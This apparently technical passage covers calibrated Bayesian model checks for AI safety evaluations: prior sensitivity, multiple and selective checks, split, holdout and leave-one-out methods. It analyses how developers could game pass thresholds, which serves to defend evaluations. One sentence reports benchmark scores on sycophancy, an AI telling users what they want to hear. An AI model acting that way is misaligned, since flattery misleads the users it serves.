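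AI systems with different harm rates can also get different values for the same pattern of misfit. Suppose a statistical model assumes one harm rate for all prompts, but the system is twice as likely to cause harm on one half of the prompts as on the other. Testers run the system 500 times on each half. If the rates are 8% and 4%, they expect 40 and 20 harmful runs. A check that compares this split with random assignments of the same 60 harmful labels gives a p-value of about 0.01. If the rates are 0.8% and 0.4%, they expect four and two harmful runs, and the same check gives a p-value of about 0.69. The model has the same relative error for both systems, but the safer system produces too few harmful runs for the check to detect it.

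Two AI systems can also get the same calibrated value when one causes harm ten times as often as the other. With the Beta(1, 99) prior, whose mean is 1%, a system with 10 harmful runs in 1,000 had a cppp of 0.39 for the total. A system with 100 harmful runs in 1,000 gets the same value with a Beta(1, 9) prior, whose mean is 10%. The values match because each system caused harm about as often as its testers expected.

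Evaluators who want to know which of two AI systems is safer should compare the harm rates directly, although that takes a lot of data. In Kaur's example, the systems have harm rates of 1% and 0.5%, and testers need about 3,679 prompts per system for an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a one-sided test at the 5% level. With XSTest's 250 prompts, they would detect it 15% of the time, and with SafetyBench's 2,100, 59% of the time. None of the eight suites in the analysis reaches 80%. Kaur notes that comparing two systems is harder than bounding the harm rate of one, so a suite can be large enough to bound a rate but too small for a comparison.

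### Widening the prior

The cppp can change greatly with the prior even when the estimates hardly change. The table uses the earlier example, with 100 measurements, a known standard deviation of 1 and a sample mean 2.5 above the prior mean. It gives the posterior mean as a difference from the prior mean.

| Prior standard deviation | Posterior mean | ppp | cppp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.475 | 0.492 | 0.013 |
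| 1.3 | 2.485 | 0.497 | 0.055 |
| 1.52 | 2.489 | 0.499 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 2.499 | 0.500 | 0.62 |

Widening the prior standard deviation from 1 to about 1.27 is enough to bring the calibrated p-value to 0.05. An analyst could easily defend either width, and the change moves the posterior mean by only about 0.01. Hjort and colleagues regard this sensitivity as correct because a wide prior is a different claim about the world, and data that contradict a narrow prior may be compatible with a wide one.

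They even suggest using the cppp to choose the prior. Suppose an analyst is confident about the prior mean but not about the prior standard deviation σ₀. The analyst can try different widths and keep the narrowest prior for which the cppp is still 0.10. In the normal example, this gives

σ₀ = (σ/√n)·√(z²/1.645² − 1),

where z is again the distance in standard errors. For the data in the table, z is 25 and σ₀ is about 1.52. If z is between −1.645 and 1.645, the data do not clash even with a very sharp prior, so the analyst can use one.

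Tuning the prior this way is a reasonable way to choose it, but it makes a later pass threshold meaningless, because the cppp is then at least 0.10 for every possible data set and no evaluation can fail at 0.05. The proof that calibrated values are uniform assumes that the prior does not depend on the data. If a pass depends on the prior, evaluators therefore have to fix it before they see any results.

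A developer who chooses the prior can make the evaluation easier to pass by choosing a wide one, even if the prior is fixed in advance. With a prior standard deviation of 5, a system fails only if the sample mean is more than 9.8 from the prior mean, compared with 1.97 for a standard deviation of 1. Each threshold has a 5% false-alarm rate under its own prior. To compare developers, a regulator would have to set one calibration prior for all of them. Developers could also report the prior width at which their result crosses the threshold, here 1.27, so that readers can judge whether a prior that wide is plausible.

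### Running many checks and reporting some

A single check covers only one aspect of the data, so evaluators have good reason to run several. If they run 20 independent calibrated checks at 5% each, a correct statistical model fails at least one 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64). Without calibration, the failure rate can be even higher. Rubin-Delanchy and Lawson prove that the smallest of m independent posterior predictive p-values is x or below with probability at most 1 − (1 − 2x)ᵐ, and that some statistical models reach this bound. For 20 checks and a cut-off of 0.05, the bound is 88%.

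Covington and Miller (2025), in *Bayesian model criticism using uniform parametrization checks*, recommend standard corrections when analysts run several checks. The simplest is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the cut-off by the number of checks. With 20 checks, a cut-off of 0.05 becomes 0.0025 for each check, and the chance of any false alarm is at most 5% even if the checks are dependent.

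Correcting the cut-off for multiple checks lowers power. Suppose a check based on a normally distributed statistic detects a certain defect 80% of the time at a cut-off of 0.05. It detects the same defect 59% of the time at 0.01, the corrected cut-off for five checks, and 41% of the time at 0.0025, the corrected cut-off for 20. If only one of the 20 checks responds to the defect, adding the other 19 roughly halves the chance of detecting it.

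That trade-off may be wrong for safety. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) discusses studies of how much AI helps people cause harm, where missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. It recommends reporting both raw and corrected p-values and using lenient corrections, because strict ones such as Bonferroni can hide real risks. The same reasoning applies when a wrong statistical model could make an AI system look safe.

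Selective reporting causes the opposite problem. Suppose a statistical model fits badly, and each of five independent checks catches this 80% of the time. A developer who reports only the highest of the five values will pass whenever at least one check misses the defect, which has a probability of 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If the developer had to pass all five checks, the probability of passing would be only 0.03%.

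*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists unadjusted multiple comparisons and selective reporting of analyses among the threats to a study's conclusions. In its example of selective reporting, a researcher publishes only the analysis with a significant result. A developer who needs to pass a check has the opposite motive and would publish only a non-significant result. The Bonferroni correction makes this problem worse because it lowers the cut-off, which makes passing easier. To keep the false-alarm rate at 5% when a developer reports the best of five independent checks, evaluators would have to raise the cut-off to 0.55, the fifth root of 0.05. To set this cut-off, they need to know how many checks the developer ran.

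Repeatedly revising the statistical model creates the same opportunity. Covington and Miller suggest alpha spending for analysts who alternate between checking and improving a statistical model. The analyst decides in advance how to divide a total false-alarm rate among successive checks, for example 2.5% for the first, 1.5% for the second and 1% for the third. This limits the chance of ever rejecting a correct statistical model to 5%, but not the chance that one of several wrong ones eventually passes. If a developer tries five wrong statistical models and each independently has an 80% chance of failing, the chance that at least one passes is 67%. Lowering the cut-off for each attempt from 0.05 to 0.01 raises that chance to about 93%.

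Checks can also pass individually when their values together are evidence of a problem. Suppose five independent checks each give a cppp of 0.15, and all pass. Fisher's method combines p-values by adding their logarithms and multiplying the sum by −2. For independent uniform values, the result has a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom per check. Here it is 19.0, which gives a combined p-value of 0.041. Rubin-Delanchy and Lawson show that the method also works for uncalibrated ppp values if there are enough of them and they are independent with the same distribution. The false-alarm rate is then no higher than the stated one, though it may be much lower.

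### Checks on the same data

Checks are rarely independent, because evaluators usually run them all on the same results. In an evaluation with 20 prompt families, a large count in one family and a large number of families without harm both indicate clustering, so checks based on them will often fail together. If 20 checks always agreed, their combined false-alarm rate would be 5%, instead of the 64% for independent checks, and passing all 20 would be no more reassuring than passing one.

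Double simulation already produces the values needed to account for this. For each simulated data set, evaluators can calculate the cppp for every check and keep the smallest, then rank the smallest value from the real data among these minimums. If the statistical model is correct and the data come from the reference distribution, this rank is uniform regardless of how the checks depend on one another. This adds little computation, because the same refit of the statistical model can be used for every check.

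The Cauchy combination method needs only the p-values. It converts each value p to tan(π(½ − p)), averages the results to get A, and gives ½ − arctan(A)/π as the combined p-value. Covington and Miller used it to combine dependent p-values from different posterior draws, and found that its false-alarm rate stayed close to the stated rate for cut-offs below 0.05. *LOO-PIT predictive model checking* uses it to combine values for individual data points.

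For five checks with values of 0.01, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the combined value is 0.051, about five times the smallest. If all five values are 0.04, the combined value is 0.04, whereas the Bonferroni correction gives 0.20. But the method is risky for evaluations that produce counts. If a check uses the total number of harmful runs and there are none, its cppp is exactly 1. The average is then minus infinity and the combined value is 1, regardless of the other values.

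Cademartori takes a different approach and builds the dependence into the p-value itself. His joint p-value for statistics T₁, …, T_d is the probability that replicated data exceed the observed data on all of them at once:

joint p = Pr( T₁(y_rep) > T₁(y_obs) and … and T_d(y_rep) > T_d(y_obs) | data ).

This can reveal a conflict that the separate checks miss. With 20 prompt families and one shared harm rate, a low rate might explain why most families show no harm, and a higher rate might explain a large count in one family. Each statistic could then look acceptable when averaged over the posterior, even though no single rate explains both.

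The joint value shrinks as analysts add statistics, even if the statistical model is correct, so 0.05 is not a suitable cut-off for it. For two independent statistics and a known parameter, a joint value of 0.01 or less occurs 5.6% of the time. Cademartori therefore derives a bound on how often a correct statistical model gives a value of α or less:

Pr(joint p ≤ α) ≤ the minimum over s of [ ∫₀ˢ F(t) dt ] / (s − α), for s between α and 1.

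Here F is the cumulative distribution function of the joint p-value calculated at the true parameter instead of averaged over the posterior. With a single continuous statistic, F(t) = t and the expression becomes s²/(2(s − α)). Its minimum is 2α, at s = 2α, so the bound generalizes Meng's result for a single ppp. Estimating F requires many simulated data sets but no refitting, because the simulations use only the prior and the statistical model.

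Cademartori tests the method on 100 values from a skewed beta distribution, using a model that allows only symmetric distributions. The two checks use the sample's 5% and 95% quantiles. The model can match either quantile, but no parameter value matches both. The posterior predictive p-values are 0.067 and 0.027, and calibration reduces them to 0.025 and 0.012. These calibrated values do not account for running two checks, and a Bonferroni correction would double the smaller one to 0.024. The bound for the joint p-value is 0.009 and needs no such correction.

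The advantage depends on the choice of statistics. If one statistic tends to be high when another is low under the statistical model, both will rarely exceed their observed values together even when the statistical model is correct, so a small joint p-value is weaker evidence against it. Cademartori simulated such cases with two to four statistics. When each separate ppp was 0.1, three statistics were enough to bring the bound below 0.1 at every level of dependence he tried. When each was 0.4, adding statistics made the bound worse. The joint p-value is therefore least reliable when the separate values are close to one half, where ppp values usually cluster.

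### What a comparable report would contain

Evaluators can prevent tuning and selection only if they commit to their choices before testing. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which studies how the software around an AI model affects its measured safety, calls preregistration "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation. The study preregistered 29 analytic choices, including question format, which can change how models rank. On questions about sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, GPT-5.2 scored highest in multiple-choice form, but Opus 4.6 scored highest when the same items were open-ended.

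Some reporting standards already cover much of the information a calibrated check would need. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) calls for evaluators to justify the number of runs, state the smallest effect they could detect, and explain how they handled multiple comparisons and checked their statistical assumptions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, requires developers to state which results would have changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also say whether they preregistered that interpretation publicly or with a credible third party.

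A report on a calibrated check could follow the same principles. In this example, 4 of 400 evaluation runs end in harm, all in the same prompt family.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Statistical model and prior | One harm rate for all runs, with a uniform prior from 0 to 1 |
| Reference distribution | Data sets with the same total of harmful runs, assigned to the 400 runs at random |
| Discrepancy | Largest number of harmful runs in any family; no other checks run |
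| Number of runs | 20 families with 20 runs each, fixed in advance |
| Power | 93% if one family has a harm rate of 20% and the others have none |
| Calibrated value | 0.00009 |
| Effect size | 20% harm in the affected family (95% interval 6% to 44%), and none in 380 other runs |

Fixing the total also fixes the posterior, so the ppp depends only on the largest count. The calibrated value is therefore the probability that four randomly assigned harmful labels all fall in the same family.

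The report should also give the number of simulated data sets and posterior draws. With 1,000 posterior draws, Paganin and de Valpine reproduced Hjort and colleagues' ppp values for the dipper data, 0.060 and 0.075. With 10,000 draws, they got 0.064 and 0.083. The two groups' cppp values for the smaller statistical model, 0.044 and 0.022, would fall on opposite sides of a threshold of 0.03.

A high cppp does not show that the misfit is small. To show that, evaluators can use an equivalence test, which *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends for nonsignificant results. The test sets a largest tolerable difference, as the ±0.05 rule of Sohail and colleagues does, and requires the data to rule out anything larger. With the limits of 2 percentage points used in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, an evaluation would need about 1,900 independent runs to have an 80% chance of confirming a predicted harm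 rate of 10% when the true rate is exactly 10%.

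## Do other checks give uniform values without double simulation?

Several other checks give uniform or nearly uniform values without computing a new posterior for every artificial data set. Most either keep the tested information out of the posterior or use a discrepancy with a known distribution. Many of their guarantees hold only in large samples.

### Fitting on one part of the data and testing on the rest

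A holdout check, also called a split check, uses different data for fitting and testing.

1. Divide the data into a fitting part and a test part.
2. Fit the statistical model to the fitting part only.
3. From this posterior, simulate replicated data sets of the same size as the test part.
4. Compute the share of them whose discrepancy is at least as large as that of the test part.

This check takes one fit, on less data than usual. If the statistical model, including its prior, is right, then given the fitting part, the test part comes from the distribution in step 3. The result is then an ordinary p-value, which is uniform for any continuous discrepancy that depends only on the data. Like the guarantee for the cppp, this one holds on average over the prior.

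Moran and colleagues proved a stronger result for large samples, as did Li and Huggins (2022) in *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks*. If the discrepancy is approximately normal, as most averages are, the p-values become uniform whatever the true parameter is. An early version of Moran and colleagues' paper proposed a "population predictive check", which averages the p-value over new data sets from the true distribution. Li and Huggins found in simulations that its false-alarm rate was wrong, and Moran and colleagues replaced it with the holdout check.

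Moran and colleagues also found that the holdout check rejected the overfitted regression that the cppp had passed, because coefficients fitted to random errors predict new data badly. The holdout check also rejects a normal model for Cauchy data with a probability that approaches 1 as the sample grows, even when the discrepancy is only the sample mean. This is because the difference between the means of two Cauchy samples doesn't tend to shrink with sample size, as it would under a normal model.

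The check is weaker when the statistical model predicts the average value of the discrepancy correctly. Li and Huggins show that a two-sided check at the 5% level then rejects with a probability that approaches

2Φ(−1.96/ρ),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and ρ compares the real variation in the data with the variation that the statistical model predicts. At ρ = 1 the formula gives 5%, and it gives less if the real data vary less than predicted, so the check misses models that are too vague. In one simulation, Li and Huggins fitted a Poisson distribution to counts whose variance was 201 times their mean. The formula gives 89%, and the simulated power stayed near 90% however much data they used. The ppp for the same discrepancy, the mean, almost never rejected.

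The same limit applies to clustered harm. With 25 runs per prompt family and a correlation of 0.1 between runs in the same family, the total number of harmful runs has 3.4 times the variance that a shared harm rate predicts. If evaluators fit the shared rate to some families and test the total in others, the check rejects about 29% of the time, even with very many families.

Li and Huggins therefore propose a divided check. The analyst splits the data into k folds, runs a separate split check in each, and uses a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to check whether the k p-values are uniform. The number of folds should grow slightly more slowly than the square root of the number of observations. Under their conditions, the divided check has the right false-alarm rate in large samples, and its power approaches 1 if the single-split values are not uniform. On New York flight delays, which a geometric distribution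 fits poorly, the divided check's power quickly reached 1 as the sample grew, while the single check's power stayed near 0.5 and the ppp's stayed at zero.

This solution does not suit rare harms. For 1,000 runs, the recommended rule gives 29 folds of about 34, with 17 runs in each test part. At a harm rate of 1%, 84% of the test parts contain no harmful run. The p-values for the total number of harmful runs in these parts all equal 1, so the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would reject even a correct statistical model.

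Strong priors are also a problem. Li and Huggins advise against the single check when the prior supplies 10% or more of the information in the posterior, and against the divided check when it supplies 1% or more. A Beta(1, 99) prior carries as much information as 100 runs. With 500 runs in the fitting part, it supplies 17% of the information in the posterior, which is too much for either check.

The result also depends on how the data are split. For the standard deviation of Newcomb's speed-of-light data, Li and Huggins report a two-sided ppp of 0.944 but a split value of 0.000. The split value probably depends on which part of the split contains the two extremely low measurements. Evaluators would have to fix the split before seeing any results, or a developer could try splits until one passed.

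### Splitting by run or by prompt family

Evaluators can split their data by run, with some runs from every prompt family in each part, or by family, with each family entirely in one part. The table compares these splits for the evaluation in which one of 20 families produced all 10 harmful runs. The split by run puts 25 runs from each family in each part and divides the harmful runs equally. The split by family puts ten families in each part. All values are two-sided.

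| Statistical model | Discrepancy | Split by run | Split by family |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared harm rate | Total number of harmful runs | about 1 | below 0.002 |
| Separate harm rates with uniform priors | Largest family count | about 0.9 | below 0.000001 |

With these discrepancies, both models pass the split by run, which tests whether they predict more runs on the same families. Both fail the split by family, which tests predictions for families left out of the fit. The model with a shared rate fails because the harmful runs all fall in one part of the split. The model with separate rates fails because it has only its uniform prior for a new family, and that prior predicts harm in half of all runs. The split by family is more relevant to a safety decision about requests that testers did not write.

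Li and Huggins found a similar pattern in simulations with eight observations per group. When the group means came from a skewed distribution instead of the assumed normal one, splitting by group detected the error far more often than the ppp. When the observations within groups had twice the assumed variance, splitting within groups worked better than splitting by group, but the ppp beat every split check. The fitted parameters could not match the ppp's discrepancy, an average of upper quartiles within groups.

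Holding back data can also greatly reduce power. In the earlier example with a 20% harm rate in one of 20 families and 20 runs per family, the check based on random assignment of the harmful labels detected the clustering 93% of the time. A holdout check on the largest count, with each family's runs divided equally between the parts, detects it only about a third of the time. Doubling the number of runs raises this to about two thirds, but the random-assignment check would then detect the clustering more than 99% of the time.

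### Removing the tested information

Bayarri and Berger's partial posterior predictive p-value uses all the data for testing but removes the information in the test statistic T from the posterior. Bayarri and Castellanos give the formula

π(θ | y without t) ∝ f(y | θ)·π(θ) / f(t | θ).

Here π(θ) is the prior, f(y | θ) is the probability of the data, t is the observed value of T, and f(t | θ) is the probability of that value. The analyst draws θ from this partial posterior, simulates replicated data, and compares them with the real data as usual.

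In the evaluation with 10 harmful runs in one family, let T be the largest number of harmful runs in any family. The partial posterior divides out the probability that T = 10, which almost exactly cancels the affected family's contribution. The result is close to the posterior from the other 950 runs, all of them clean, and has a mean harm rate of about 0.1%. The p-value falls from about 6 in 100 million to less than one in a trillion.

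Robins and colleagues proved that partial posterior values become uniform in large samples. They are hard to compute because f(t | θ) rarely has a formula in a complex statistical model. *p-Values for Model Evaluation* (2010) leaves the method out of its comparison because nobody knew a general way to compute it for realistic problems. Moran and colleagues add that the analyst has to repeat the calculation for each new discrepancy, whereas one holdout fit can be used for many discrepancies.

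The method also fails to remove dependence on the prior when T contains all the information about θ. *Identifiability and Falsifiability* (2023) points out that the partial posterior is then the prior, so the result is Box's prior predictive p-value. The total number of harmful runs is such a T when all runs share one harm rate, so its partial value equals its cppp and depends just as heavily on the prior.

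Bayarri and Berger's conditional predictive p-value uses a second statistic, U, to learn about θ. The analyst compares T with its distribution among data sets that have the observed value of U. If U contains all the information about θ in the data, this distribution does not depend on θ or the prior. With one shared harm rate, the total number of harmful runs contains all this information, so the random-assignment check gives a conditional predictive p-value. The check's false-alarm rate never exceeds the stated rate, whatever the harm rate or number of runs, and the check needs no holdout set or fitted posterior.

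Hierarchical models rarely have a statistic that works this well. A related method in *Partially Bayes p-values for large scale inference* (2025) conditions on only part of the data to run many tests at once. The paper proves that the method's p-values are exactly uniform when averaged over the prior.

### Discrepancies with a known distribution

If a discrepancy is pivotal, the analyst can take its p-value from a known distribution. *A Bayesian χ² Test for Goodness-of-Fit* (Johnson, 2004) constructs an approximately pivotal discrepancy for a wide range of statistical models in which the observations are independent given the parameters.

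1. Draw one value of θ from the posterior.
2. For each observation, compute the probability at that θ of a value no larger than the observed one.
3. Sort these n probabilities into K bins, where bin k should hold a share p_k of them, and count the number m_k in each.
4. Compute R = Σ (m_k − np_k)² / (np_k).

If the statistical model is correct, R has a chi-squared distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom in large samples, regardless of how many parameters the model has. For discrete data, the analyst can instead use fixed bins and compute each bin's probability at the drawn θ.

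This check gives uniform values because it uses a single draw from the posterior. If θ comes from the prior and the data come from the statistical model, that draw has the same joint distribution with the data as the true θ. A p-value computed at the draw is therefore uniform, like one computed at the true θ. Cademartori notes that this sampled p-value is exactly uniform for any continuous test statistic and takes very little compute.

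Its weakness is that the verdict depends on which posterior draw is used. Suppose 10 of 1,000 runs end in harm, the runs share one harm rate with a uniform prior, and the test statistic is the total number of harmful runs. The middle 90% of posterior draws give p-values from about 0.10 to 0.97, and about 2% of draws give a value below 0.05. Averaging the p-values over the draws removes this randomness, but the average is the ppp, whose values cluster.

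Johnson suggests reporting how many posterior draws give an R above its 95th percentile. These values are correlated because the draws come from the same posterior, so a formal test based on them needs simulations about as demanding as calibration. Covington and Miller avoid such simulations by using the Cauchy combination to combine p-values from different draws. But when *LOO-PIT predictive model checking* tested two versions of the Cauchy combination on correct hierarchical models, they gave false alarms 6% to 11% of the time at a 5% cut-off.

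For continuous data, Shen avoids both the random draw and the clustering by choosing a particular discrepancy for the ordinary ppp. It is the modified Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic,

T = √n · max |Fₙ(y) − F_θ̂(y)|,

where Fₙ(y) is the share of observations at or below y, F_θ̂(y) is the share that the fitted distribution predicts, and the maximum is over all y. In large samples, T has nearly the same distribution for every θ that the posterior considers plausible, so averaging over the posterior changes almost nothing and the ppp is approximately uniform.

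Shen simulated data from a gamma distribution and found values close to uniform with only ten observations and a reasonable prior. A badly chosen prior made the values too small in small samples, but most of this effect was gone by 100 observations. Using the maximum likelihood estimate for θ̂ reduces the effect of the prior and avoids refitting the statistical model to every replicated data set. The theorem covers independent continuous observations, so it could apply to the time an AI system takes to complete a task, but not to harm labels.

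### Leaving out one observation at a time

*LOO-PIT predictive model checking* studies a check that leaves out each observation in turn, fits the statistical model to the rest, and computes the predicted probability of a value no larger than the one left out. These probabilities should be close to uniform if the statistical model is correct. The analyst does not have to refit the model for each observation, because reweighting the draws from a single fit to all the data usually gives a good approximation.

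The probabilities are not independent, since each observation helps predict all the others. The dependence fades as data accumulate and grows with the number of parameters that the data effectively determine. In simulations with 50 groups, an ordinary Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejected the correct statistical model at most 0.2% of the time instead of 5%. The paper proposes three tests that account for the dependence, and the best calibrated had false-alarm rates between 4.7% and 5.2%. But the new tests had almost no power when the real data had thinner tails than the statistical model assumed.

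Leaving out single runs cannot reveal clustered harm if the statistical model has one shared rate, because each run's predicted probability then depends only on its own label and the total. Evaluators would have to leave out the count for a whole family or task. The paper fits a binomial hierarchical model in a similar case, where the counts vary more than a binomial distribution allows. Two of the three new tests detected the problem more often than Covington and Miller's method, and the third, which was the best calibrated, detected it about as often.

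Counts also need the random adjustment from *Randomized Predictive P-values*. For an observed count y, the adjusted value is

p = Pr(Y < y) + u·Pr(Y = y),

where Y is a count from the statistical model and u is a random number between 0 and 1. If the statistical model gives a count of zero a probability of 10% but zeros make up 25% of the data, then 25% of the values fall below 0.10 instead of 10%, which shows the error.

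When harm is rare, most of each value is random noise. At a harm rate of 0.1%, a family with 50 runs has a 95.1% chance of having no harmful runs. A clean family like this gets a random number between 0 and 0.951, a family with one harmful run gets one between 0.951 and 0.999, and families with more harmful runs get higher values. If all 20 families are clean, their values are random numbers with almost no information about the fit. Setting u to one half removes the noise, but every clean family then gets 0.476 and the values cluster again.

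### Checking an estimated distribution of harm rates

In *Aggregated Posterior Predictive Checks for Generative Modeling*, Dutta and Moran (2026) extend the holdout check to statistical models that give each observation its own unobserved variable. They divide the data into three parts, fit the model to the first, and use the second to estimate how the unobserved variables are distributed. They then simulate new data from that estimate instead of from the prior, and compare the simulated data with the third part.

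In a simulation, Dutta and Moran used 5,000 observations for fitting, 5,000 for the estimated distribution and 1,000 for testing. The p-values were close to uniform both when the prior for the unobserved variables was correct and when it assumed a single normal distribution but the variables came from two clusters. A pass therefore supports the estimated distribution but not the prior.

Evaluators could apply the same idea to prompts, with each prompt's harm rate as its unobserved variable. The check would then test whether the estimated spread of harm rates predicts results on new prompts. It would need many prompts, since 20 families divided into three parts are too few to estimate a distribution. It would also need many runs per prompt, because with only a few, the estimated rates would still depend heavily on the prior.

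### Choosing a check for an AI evaluation

The best choice depends largely on whether running the AI system again takes more resources than refitting the statistical model. A set of short questions usually takes few resources to extend, so evaluators can fit the statistical model to all their existing results, write new prompts, and use the new results as the test part. This avoids taking data away from the fit and tests predictions for prompts outside the original set.

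For long agent tasks, where one run might cost $200, a fresh test set of 500 runs would cost $100,000, and holding back existing runs would waste expensive data. Double simulation uses every run for both fitting and testing, but evaluators have to fix and justify its prior in advance.

| Evaluation | Most suitable check | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Harm labels with one shared harm rate | Random assignment of labels with the total fixed | Little power with few harmful runs |
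| Question set with a hierarchical model and cheap runs | Holdout check on new prompts | Needs approximately normal discrepancies to be uniform at every parameter value |
| Agent tasks with a hierarchical model and costly runs | cppp from double simulation | False-alarm rate is an average over the calibration prior |
| Many tasks with repeated attempts at each | Leave-one-out check on randomized task counts | Mostly noise when harm is rare |
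| Independent continuous measurements | ppp with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic | Sensitive to bad priors in small samples |

These recommendations rest on theory and small calculations, because the published experiments do not compare all the methods. Li and Huggins left the cppp out of their simulations, and *LOO-PIT predictive model checking* excludes split and holdout checks by design. Moran and colleagues compared the cppp with the holdout check, but only on a normal mean and a regression. None of these experiments compares the two on rare yes-or-no outcomes grouped by prompt. Evaluators choosing between them could simulate evaluations of the size they plan, add the kinds of clustering they worry about, and count how often each check detects that clustering.
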